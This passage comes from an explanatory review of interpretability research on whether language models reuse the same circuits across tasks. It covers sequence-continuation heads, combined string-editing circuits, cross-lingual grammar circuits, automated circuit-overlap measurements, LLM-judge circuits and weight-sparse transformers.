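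Four heads, numbered by layer and then head as 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1, matter in all three sequence circuits, and removing any one of them lowers performance by 28 to 79 percentage points. Head 4.4 seems to detect neighbouring members of a sequence. In a prompt with months in order and numerals in random order, the months attended to each other but the numerals did not. Head 7.11 seems to pass this information on, and head 9.1 attends to the latest item and promotes the next one. Lan and Barez scored how well each head's output weights turn an item into its successor. Head 9.1 scored 87% for numerals and 91% for number words, whereas the average head scored about 3%.

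Head 9.1 works slightly differently for months. Given "August", it promotes "eighth" and "ninth" rather than "September", so another part must supply the month. MLP block 9 is the obvious candidate, since the right answer usually becomes the model's top choice only after that block. In the calendar experiments, Llama-3.1-8B also handled months through their numbers.

Head 0.1 shows why it matters what a shared part does. On numerals and number words, removing it did more damage than removing any of the other important heads, yet it probably has nothing to do with sequences. It is one of the duplicate token heads from the name circuit, so it is probably responding to phrases that the prompts repeat, such as "born in". The three tasks may share this head only because the researchers used the same templates for all of them.

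The evidence for these roles comes mainly from where the heads attend and which outputs their weights promote. This is weaker evidence than correctly predicting the effect of an intervention, but other work supports the general picture. *Successor Heads* independently describes heads that turn numbers, months and days into the next item, and a later version of Lan and Barez's study, *Towards interpretable sequence continuation*, also reports the key part of the circuit in Llama-2-7B.

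### Adding one circuit to another

If circuits are separate modules, a network restricted to two of them should be able to do both tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested this in *Circuit Compositions* on a transformer with 58 million weights. They trained it only to edit strings of symbols, so it is closer to the small multi-task networks than to a general language model. Its ten operations include copying a string, repeating it, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, and "echo", which writes the last symbol twice (ABC becomes ABCC).

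For each operation, the researchers trained a mask to select a circuit from the outputs of individual neurons, then replaced the outputs outside the circuit with their averages. The circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the neurons' outputs. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting (which moves the first symbol to the end) had Jaccard overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42, more than four times the chance level for circuits of their size. But they performed poorly on each other's operations. The reversing circuit got 1% of swaps right, and the swapping circuit got 27% of reversals right.

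Circuits for different operations replaced each other best when one operation included the other. The repeating circuit could copy with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not repeat at all.

The researchers then kept every neuron that belonged to either of two circuits.

| Circuit kept | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
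| Both | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The combined circuits could echo, which neither could do alone. Echoing looks like copying a string and then starting to reverse it, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network did it that way. The intact network could already echo, so combining the circuits restored an ability instead of creating one.

The combination also almost lost the ability to reverse, even though it contained the whole reversing circuit. Either the extra neurons interfered, or the averages used for the neurons outside both circuits did. The researchers took those averages from repeating prompts, so they may still carry a signal that the task is to repeat. Mondorf and colleagues point out that what a circuit does depends on what it excludes as well as what it includes. That makes it hard to treat the circuits as modules that can simply be added together.

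### The same grammar in two languages

Indirect object sentences have nearly the same structure in English and Chinese but use different words. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, gave both versions to BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, and recorded how often each head made a large contribution. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages and 0.48 between the English version and an English task about verb tense, so a good deal of the similarity isn't specific to this task. The researchers also used tests from the original study to check the heads' functions and found nearly the same roles in both languages.

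Similar circuits appeared in two models with the same architecture, GPT-2 small for English and a Chinese-only model. The models shared no weights or training text, so each must have learned its circuit independently. The circuits still differed in places. For example, the Chinese model had no negative name movers but had a head that lowered the score of the repeated name.

Qwen2-0.5B, a small multilingual model, had to continue text such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" in English and Chinese. English requires "walked", whereas Chinese repeats the verb unchanged. One group of attention heads copied the verb in both languages, and two other heads favoured past-tense forms and were important only in English.

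The last few MLP blocks also seemed to matter only for English. Without them, the model preferred the past form to the present form in 47% of cases, which is no better than guessing, down from 97%. In Chinese, the right verb was the top answer about as often as before (24%, down from 25%).

However, the extra parts may be specific to changing a verb's form rather than to English. The Chinese task only requires copying, and the model might still be able to do a copying-only task in English without the late MLP blocks. The model was also weak on the Chinese version from the start. The experiment does show a shared copying step, with a further step added where the grammar requires it, much as the calendar questions combined a shared addition with separate conversions.

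### Changing the prompt

Even a single task can require more than its circuit diagram shows. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names appeared twice and the three-step method would rule out both. GPT-2 small's margin for the right name fell from 3.55 to 1.23, but the model still scored that name higher in 77% of cases. Later experiments on such variants found that the model keeps the same heads but adds connections, so comparing only the heads would miss the change.

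Changing the prompt can also show whether a head's role is stable. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads that represent which task the prompt calls for. On average, two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of these heads, and the shared heads produced the same outputs. When different tasks shared a head, its outputs often differed between them. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shared head's role may change with the task. The head may respond to different facts, or its output may affect later parts differently.

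In a more demanding test of reuse, researchers choose heads using one kind of input and remove them while the model processes another. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols and selected eight heads that made its answer depend on how many of each symbol there were. They then gave the model reports about which of two states an item was in, such as open or closed, and asked which state more reports supported. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

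The effect is modest, but the heads came from inputs that look nothing like the reports. Reuse was less reliable within the symbol task itself. Heads selected for one ordering of the symbols sometimes transferred well to another, but sometimes using them gave worse results than no intervention.

### Chosen pairs and small models

These studies can show that a part does the same job in two tasks, but not how often that happens, because they compare related tasks, and a random pair would probably have much less in common. Merullo and colleagues knew the Colored Objects task from earlier work and chose it because it required a strategy similar to the name circuit's. Lan and Barez picked sequences that all map onto the natural numbers, and the string operations are related by design.

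The models are also small, and several date from 2019. In a preliminary look at bigger versions of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The name and colour tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, five of the top heads for names still behaved as movers or negative movers on colours, though they were not among the top ten for that task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so it can perform the same operation in two tasks with different heads.

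The operation may vary between models too. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models with about a billion weights and reports that they differ in which heads are important for the name task and in the type of attention pattern those heads use. The close match between the English and Chinese models may therefore be partly due to their identical architecture.

Someone who compares only the lists of heads found for different tasks can also underestimate how much the tasks share. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a common component whose effect carried over to unrelated kinds of relation.

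## Automated measurements of overlap between circuits

The case studies compared pairs of tasks chosen by hand, so they can't show how much the circuits for two arbitrary tasks overlap. Measuring that requires using the same method to find circuits for many tasks in several models. Patching every part individually would take too long, so automated methods estimate all the effects together and keep the parts with the largest ones.

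### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching starts with a clean prompt and a corrupted one that has a different answer. It estimates how much the log-probability of the right answer on the clean prompt would change if a researcher patched in a part's activation from the corrupted one. The estimate uses the gradient, which is the rate at which that log-probability changes when the activation changes slightly:

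score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

If the patch would lower an activation by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the score is −0.6. For a part that outputs many numbers, the method adds up the products. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the model's parts.

The estimate is inaccurate when the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of patching. Suppose increasing a part's activation from 0 to 1 raises the log-probability by 1, and increasing it further has no effect. The part's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching it would lower the log-probability by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the part gets a score of zero.

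Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP-IG to deal with this. It averages the gradient over several points from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. With five points, the part in the example might have activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

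Another method, relevance patching (RelP), needs only one backward pass. It changes the gradient calculation, for example by treating attention patterns as fixed. Both methods approximate the same kind of patch, so one might expect them to find similar circuits.

### One circuit from 1,000 examples

Li and Subramani applied both methods to five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", completing Mary-and-John sentences, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering easy science questions and hard ones from ARC, a set of multiple-choice school exam questions.

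For each addition problem, the corrupted prompt was another addition problem. For the three multiple-choice tasks, the researchers reordered the answers so that a different letter became correct. The question stayed the same, so the comparison favours parts that connect the right answer to its letter over parts that store scientific knowledge.

For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components (70 of 700 in Llama-3.2-3B). The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. If the selections were random, almost no component would be selected that often, so even a low rate of reuse reflects some regularity.

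The researchers then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. As a control, they removed the same number and kinds of parts, chosen at random from outside the circuit. They did all this for components and again for individual MLP neurons.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
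| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits recur reliably across examples, but removing a task's own circuit does little more damage than removing another task's. The neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but they contain only a small fraction of the neurons the method selects on any one example. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

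Examples that reuse few neurons can still have something important in common. In Gemma 2 2B, the method selects about 24,000 neurons per example, and a task's circuit contains an average of 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons. Removing this circuit, which is less than 1% of the neurons, seriously damages performance on most tasks.

The 10% cut-off also lowers reuse. If a task needs only a few hundred neurons, most of the 24,000 will be marginal and vary from prompt to prompt. With a cut-off of 1%, the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 350 neurons out of roughly 2,400 selected per example. Its reuse is then between 7% and 15%, compared with 4% at the 10% cut-off. That is still far below the figure for components, so the cut-off explains only some of the difference.

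### Tasks that break the pattern

On the Mary-and-John sentences, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. One possible reason is that these circuits contain no attention heads, which perform most of the computation for this task in GPT-2 small. A test with sparse-autoencoder features suggests another reason. Li and Subramani found 256 features in Gemma 2 2B that recurred across these sentences, and removing them all left accuracy at 100%. When they removed the features selected for each individual sentence, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name vary between sentences.

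This complicates the usual procedure of averaging over many examples. The parts that recur most reliably may be those that detect the format of the prompts, and averaging removes parts that perform the task if those parts vary with the content.

Except on addition, features gave results much like those for neurons. Their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and their specificity gaps were nearly identical, at 28.3% and 29.7% of the intact model's accuracy. The feature circuits averaged 226 features, about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits. For addition, reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. This fits the evidence from the arithmetic studies that the important neurons vary from sum to sum, while the directions they write to are more stable. But a larger set of features did not make the circuits more consistent, and the features left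 up to 53% of the variance in a layer unexplained.

Addition was also an exception among components. For every pair of tasks, the researchers separated the parts found in both circuits from those found in only one, this time counting only parts selected on every example. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on the other five tasks, but on addition, removing the parts exclusive to its circuit did more. Removing those exclusive parts eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

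The results on logical expressions are weak evidence either way. The models got between 57% and 88% of them right, and guessing would get about half, so accuracy had little room to fall.

### The blocks that every circuit contains

In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG placed 17 components in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention from the end of the prompt to the marker at the beginning, which is common for heads that aren't needed on a given prompt. Another attended to the numbers in additions, the names in Mary-and-John sentences and the truth values in logical expressions, so it may collect whatever information the task requires. Li and Subramani didn't analyse the 14 MLP blocks, but they suggest that such blocks have general functions, like supplying stored knowledge or putting tokens into a form that later parts can use.

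Component circuits overlap largely because MLP blocks rank so highly in them. The top 10% in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 components, and under EAP-IG almost all of them are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two random selections of 24 would share about 22, a Jaccard overlap of 0.86. The measured overlaps in the two Gemma models range from 0.62 to 1.00 and therefore provide very little evidence about whether tasks share anything in particular.

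Removing a circuit that contains nearly every MLP block in the model would probably disrupt any task. A random set of components from outside the circuit can't contain as many of these blocks, so the circuit's necessity score compares a drastic removal with a milder one.

Attention heads overlap much less. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks, so it shares every block that appears in another circuit. It shares an average of 26 components with each of the other circuits. Based on the published counts, about 18 of these are blocks and 8 are heads. Counting heads alone gives a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.12, compared with about 0.03 by chance. Some heads do seem to contribute to several quite different tasks, but far fewer than the combined figure suggests.

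### The objection to earlier claims of reuse

Li and Subramani object that the shared parts found in earlier studies may simply be parts that every task needs. These results strengthen that objection, because component circuits overlap even for tasks as different as addition and science questions.

This is a good objection to any argument that rests on an overlap figure alone. It has less force against the comparison of names and colours by Merullo and colleagues, who found an overlap of 0.78 when they counted attention heads, but much lower overlaps between these tasks and less similar ones. Their best evidence came from changing where certain heads attended and correctly predicting how later heads would respond. The best evidence from the calendar questions also came from an intervention, in which a sum patched from one task into another produced a sensible answer. We would not expect that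 result from a part that merely keeps the model running.

A lack of specificity may also be a sign that the model generalises well. Li and Subramani acknowledge that models may develop operations that serve many behaviours, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, and that this could help them handle new tasks. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B would do poorly on a specificity test that included months, weekdays and hours, but well on one that compared arithmetic with capital cities. The specificity gap therefore depends on which tasks are compared, and a small gap doesn't show whether the shared parts perform a meaningful operation or general upkeep.

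Removing whole blocks also can't establish whether two tasks share a circuit. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so ablating a block can damage two tasks that use entirely different neurons. The neuron results suggest that this happens often, since the circuits of nearly all pairs of tasks barely overlap at the neuron level. The only clear exception is the pair of ARC tasks, which come from the same exams.

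### How much depends on the method

EAP-IG and RelP often select different circuits for the same task in the same model. At the component level, their circuits have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56. In these comparisons, changing the method changes a circuit's components more than changing the task does.

This is partly because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which then appear in every circuit. Among neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task have an overlap of 0.16, while circuits for different tasks under one method have an overlap close to zero for nearly every pair. The methods therefore partly agree on which neurons belong to a task, although most of their selections differ. Both methods also show that component circuits are consistent and neuron circuits are specific, and this general contrast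 is much better supported than the membership of any one circuit.

Specificity also depends on circuit size. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of 10%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. Conversely, keeping only the top 1% of components made the addition circuit specific in most models. Differences in circuit size therefore explain some of the contrast between components and neurons.

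Consistency can also be high before a model has learned the task. The researchers followed OLMo-2-1B, a small language model with public checkpoints, through training. They measured how much of each example's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least 95% of examples. This share peaked near the start of training, at 44% to 67%, and later fell. At that peak, accuracy on addition and most of the multiple-choice questions was still near chance, so the recurring components could hardly have been a mechanism for answering correctly.

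The five main models are fairly small, and every task has a short answer that requires no written reasoning. Li and Subramani note that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable across examples and distinct between tasks.

### Overlap without shared function

Two circuits can share many parts and still behave differently. In the string-editing network, for example, the circuits for reversing and swapping overlapped well above chance, but each did badly on the other's operation. A few missing parts or connections could break a computation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argues that measuring overlap does not replace checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

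The same three researchers found the reverse in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), where circuits with similar abilities did not have similar parts. They compared five formal tasks, which test knowledge of language such as its grammatical rules, with five functional tasks, which require using language for something else, such as reasoning. If the model had a single network for formal language, the circuits for the formal tasks should have overlapped heavily with each other, but they did not. However, when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, the formal circuits were better at formal tasks than at functional ones.

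An overlap score can identify parts worth investigating and can show that two tasks rely on different parts under a given method. Finding out whether shared parts do the same thing in both tasks requires a further test, such as running one task's circuit on the other task.

### Variants of a single task

To judge the overlap between two tasks, one needs to know how much overlap to expect within a single task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of items. The tasks were completing Mary-and-John sentences, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, which means identifying what is in a particular box after a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C".

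They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks a model couldn't do. Here a circuit is the top 5% of the model's connections rather than a set of components. They grouped the variants by task, model and type of change. Across these groups, the mean overlap between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66.

Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's data overlap by only 0.58, so the upper end of the range for different variants is about as high as the method can be expected to reach. Random selections would overlap by 0.026, so even the least similar variants have a good deal in common. The lowest overlap came from GPT-2 small when letters replaced the names in the Mary-and-John sentences.

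The researchers also ran each circuit on the other variants. They counted a transfer as successful if the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on the new variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did, allowing for sampling error.

| Circuits transfer | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| In both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

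Overlap hardly predicts whether circuits can replace each other. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three had an overlap of only 0.36, yet each did as well as the other on both variants. For two variants of the Mary-and-John task, one with a third person and one with an extra sentence, the overlap was higher, at 0.47, but neither circuit could fully replace the other.

One-way transfers may mean that one variant needs everything the other does and more. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first box in a list of eight scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last-box circuit scored 0.93 on them. (A score of 1 matches the full model, and higher scores are possible.) The last-box circuit also worked well on questions about the first box. Such failures suggest that the model doesn't look up every position in quite the same way. However, only seven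 pairs failed in both directions, so the evidence for completely different mechanisms within one task is limited.

Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit that performs well may describe more than one mechanism. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The researchers then ran the usual search for one circuit on an equal mix of examples from the two tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 15% came only from the original addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both.

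Someone who didn't know that the data contained two tasks couldn't tell from the high scores. The same could happen with a single task whose examples need different mechanisms. With a simpler version of attribution patching, however, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

As a remedy, the researchers grouped examples by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. This grouping separated different tasks cleanly. Within a task, it mostly separated the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed in both directions, but for the other pairs it was not consistently more informative than splitting the examples at random.

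### Removing one task's retrieval heads

Another way to test for sharing is to remove the heads found for one task and measure the damage to other tasks. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues did this for eight tasks that involve finding a particular fact in a company's annual report. In three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, removing the heads that mattered most for one task broadly damaged performance on the others. Restoring those heads' normal outputs recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability, while restoring random heads did not, so the heads carry information about the answer.

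This looks like a shared pool of retrieval heads rather than a separate circuit for each kind of fact. But all eight tasks are forms of retrieval, so the experiment doesn't show how the same removals would affect arithmetic or grammar.

The three models were more alike in which tasks were vulnerable than in which groups of heads were important. The damage from removing each task's heads in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. How much performance on each task fell when heads were removed explained 18% to 59%. Some kinds of fact may be harder to find, whichever heads a model uses.

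Retrieval heads also seem to help models read text in images. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) examines two models that accept both images and text. In the older one, Qwen2-VL, removing heads that retrieve and copy text substantially reduced its ability to transcribe images. In Qwen3-VL, removing 27 of 448 heads raised the error rate on text from 0.012 to 0.166 and lowered a score for transcribing formulas from 0.970 to 0.528, but the effect depended more on the number of heads removed than it did in Qwen2-VL. The heads used for retrieval and for transcription are largely but not entirely the same. Transcribing an image involves copying its contents, so both abilities plausibly use the same copying operation.

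### Models used as judges

Companies and researchers often ask a language model to grade text, but its verdict can change with the form of the question. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching sentences as 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the cause of such contradictions in five models. Using the same texts, they traced one circuit that gives a rating from 1 to 5 and another that chooses a label such as "Yes" or "No". They call the parts common to both circuits the latent evaluator and think the remaining parts turn its judgement into a rating or a label.

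The judging tasks ranged from grammar to restaurant reviews, and in Gemma-3-12B any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. To check whether those components were just generally useful, Feldhus and colleagues removed the evaluator and tested the models' knowledge. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical medicine, alongside the average accuracy after three random removals.

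| Model | Components removed | Intact model | Without the evaluator | Without random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In every model except Gemma-3-12B, removing the evaluator did less harm than the random removals or no harm at all. The researchers report that progressively removing the evaluator's connections in these four models made their ratings collapse. They take this as evidence that the evaluator is specialised for judging.

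The two larger of these models support that conclusion better than the two smaller ones. The smaller two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, lost about 30 points on clinical questions, which is little evidence that judging is separate from knowledge. That loss compares favourably with the loss from random removals only because the random removals reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Most of the removed components were MLP blocks, and some blocks are far more important than others. In Qwen2.5-14B, the results of the three random removals had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the average depends heavily on which blocks were chosen.

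The researchers also tested whether the evaluator has the same function in both formats. They recorded its activations while a model gave a text five stars, then inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the answer positive in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks and in 66% of cases on reviews. It also did so for all the remaining grammar examples, though there were few of these. This consistent effect is much better evidence of a shared function than the overlap between the circuits.

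Results were less predictable in other models. In Gemma-3-27B, the insertion worked in 97% of cases when the task was comparing two sentences' meanings, but in fewer than 1% when it was deciding whether one sentence followed from another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the insertion changed the answer in at most a quarter of cases on any task tested. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the later parts that produce the answer, partly because changing a single direction in the evaluator's activations could still shift the output. They acknowledge that in those models the evaluator's activations might instead be specific to the rating format.

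## Language models with weights made sparse or split into parts

Researchers who find blurred boundaries between the parts of an ordinary language model can train a different model with clearer boundaries. They can also keep the ordinary model and search its weights for better units than heads, MLP blocks or neurons.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with most weights held at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. The share they kept shrank over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, which are single entries of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many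 channels. Sparsity penalties had already separated tasks in small multi-task networks, but predicting code requires many more behaviours.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask to select a small set of nodes that kept the task loss low. The nodes are the model's neurons, its attention channels, and the points where a block reads or writes one residual channel. They fixed each node outside the mask at its average value over the training data. The circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, so its wiring diagram shows individual weights.

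The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models with almost no zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the intact sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Nine connections that close a string

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening token. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second signal from there to the end of the string, where it raises the score of whichever mark opened the string.

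The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have a total of 41 edges, so most of their connections are not used for this task. Some nodes, but not all, keep exactly the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

A second circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close just one.

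Gao and colleagues confirmed that the intact model makes this mistake on long lists. They also made it close one bracket too many by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. These successful predictions about new inputs are better evidence for the circuit than its small size. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, although other mechanisms could cause the same failure.

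The bracket circuit is less self-contained than the string circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues hand-picked the circuits they studied because they seemed simple, so more typical circuits are probably more complex.

### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect such models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

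Some of the extra compute that sparse models need comes from neurons that stop working during training and from software that handles scattered zeros inefficiently, so not all of it reflects how much ordinary models gain by sharing parts. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains why the extra compute may still be worthwhile, because making weights sparse is a straightforward way to ensure that few parts interact, with no small stray weights between the others.

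### Circuits that pruning invents

A small circuit that performs well can still be an inaccurate description of the model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on short English stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two pronoun tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

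Drori then used the same pruning method on a nonsense task. When a sentence begins with "when", a name and an action, the word after the action is normally "he" or "she". The pruned model instead had to output "is" for male names and "when" for female names. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes. There was no reason for the intact model to have learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled a new mechanism from parts that normally do other things.

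Pruning can also pick the wrong mechanism for a real task. Drori's model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". During pruning, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the intact model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, as expected if they relied on the second name.

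Part of the problem comes from a step that rescales the residual stream before the model produces its scores. Removing most nodes shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few weak contributions to the right answer can look sufficient. When Drori kept the scaling at its normal value, matching the same loss took much larger circuits, but these did not reliably behave more like the intact model on new sentences.

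These problems may be less severe in the circuits that Gao and colleagues found. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values and patched individual nodes to check the circuits they interpreted. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have had around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training, and suggests checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a stricter pruning method.

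### One rule for one weight

Researchers can start from a single weight instead of choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether one short rule can describe where a weight matters across all the kinds of text the model was trained on.

The researchers set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules describing those tokens. Each rule is a small computer program that checks the current token and its neighbours. To score a rule, they first set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applied, then set it to zero only where the rule applied.

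Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 1 unit, so this recovers 0.9 of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves an increase of 8 units, so this recovers 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. One weight passed with an almost perfect score for the rule that the current token is "import" or "from", two common words in Python.

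The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. For the robust rate, the researchers tested each rule on ten more text samples and counted only weights whose average score was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
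| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparse training raised the robust rate from 1.5% to 9.6%, but even in the best model 85% of the nonzero weights failed.

Many weights have effects too small to distinguish from measurement noise. Among the sparse models' high-impact weights, roughly a quarter passed. The rules are also limited to checking nearby tokens and cannot express a condition like "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule scored −0.98 when it could check only the current token and 0.83 when it could look back up to eight tokens. The pass rates also depend on how the rules are worded. Using a different language model to write them changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but left the order of the four models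 the same, so the gap between sparse and dense models is more informative than the exact percentages.

Some of the failures may occur because a weight can have several unrelated uses. Even a neuron with one obvious label can combine several narrower functions. For example, one neuron that responds to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, and the best rules for some of these weights picked out numbers with one, two or three digits.

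A passing score shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes or whether only one task uses it. Dense models could still have meaningful parts despite their low rates, since a single weight may be a poor unit for analyzing them. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that whole neurons work about as well as sparse-autoencoder features.

### Bridges between sparse and dense models

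Clean circuits in a sparse model show that a model can do a task with a few separate parts. An ordinary model may do the same task differently, because nothing in its training limits the number of connections.

To link sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one. Before each attention or MLP block, they added a bridge that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that hybrids, in which one model started the computation and the other finished it, matched the dense model's output.

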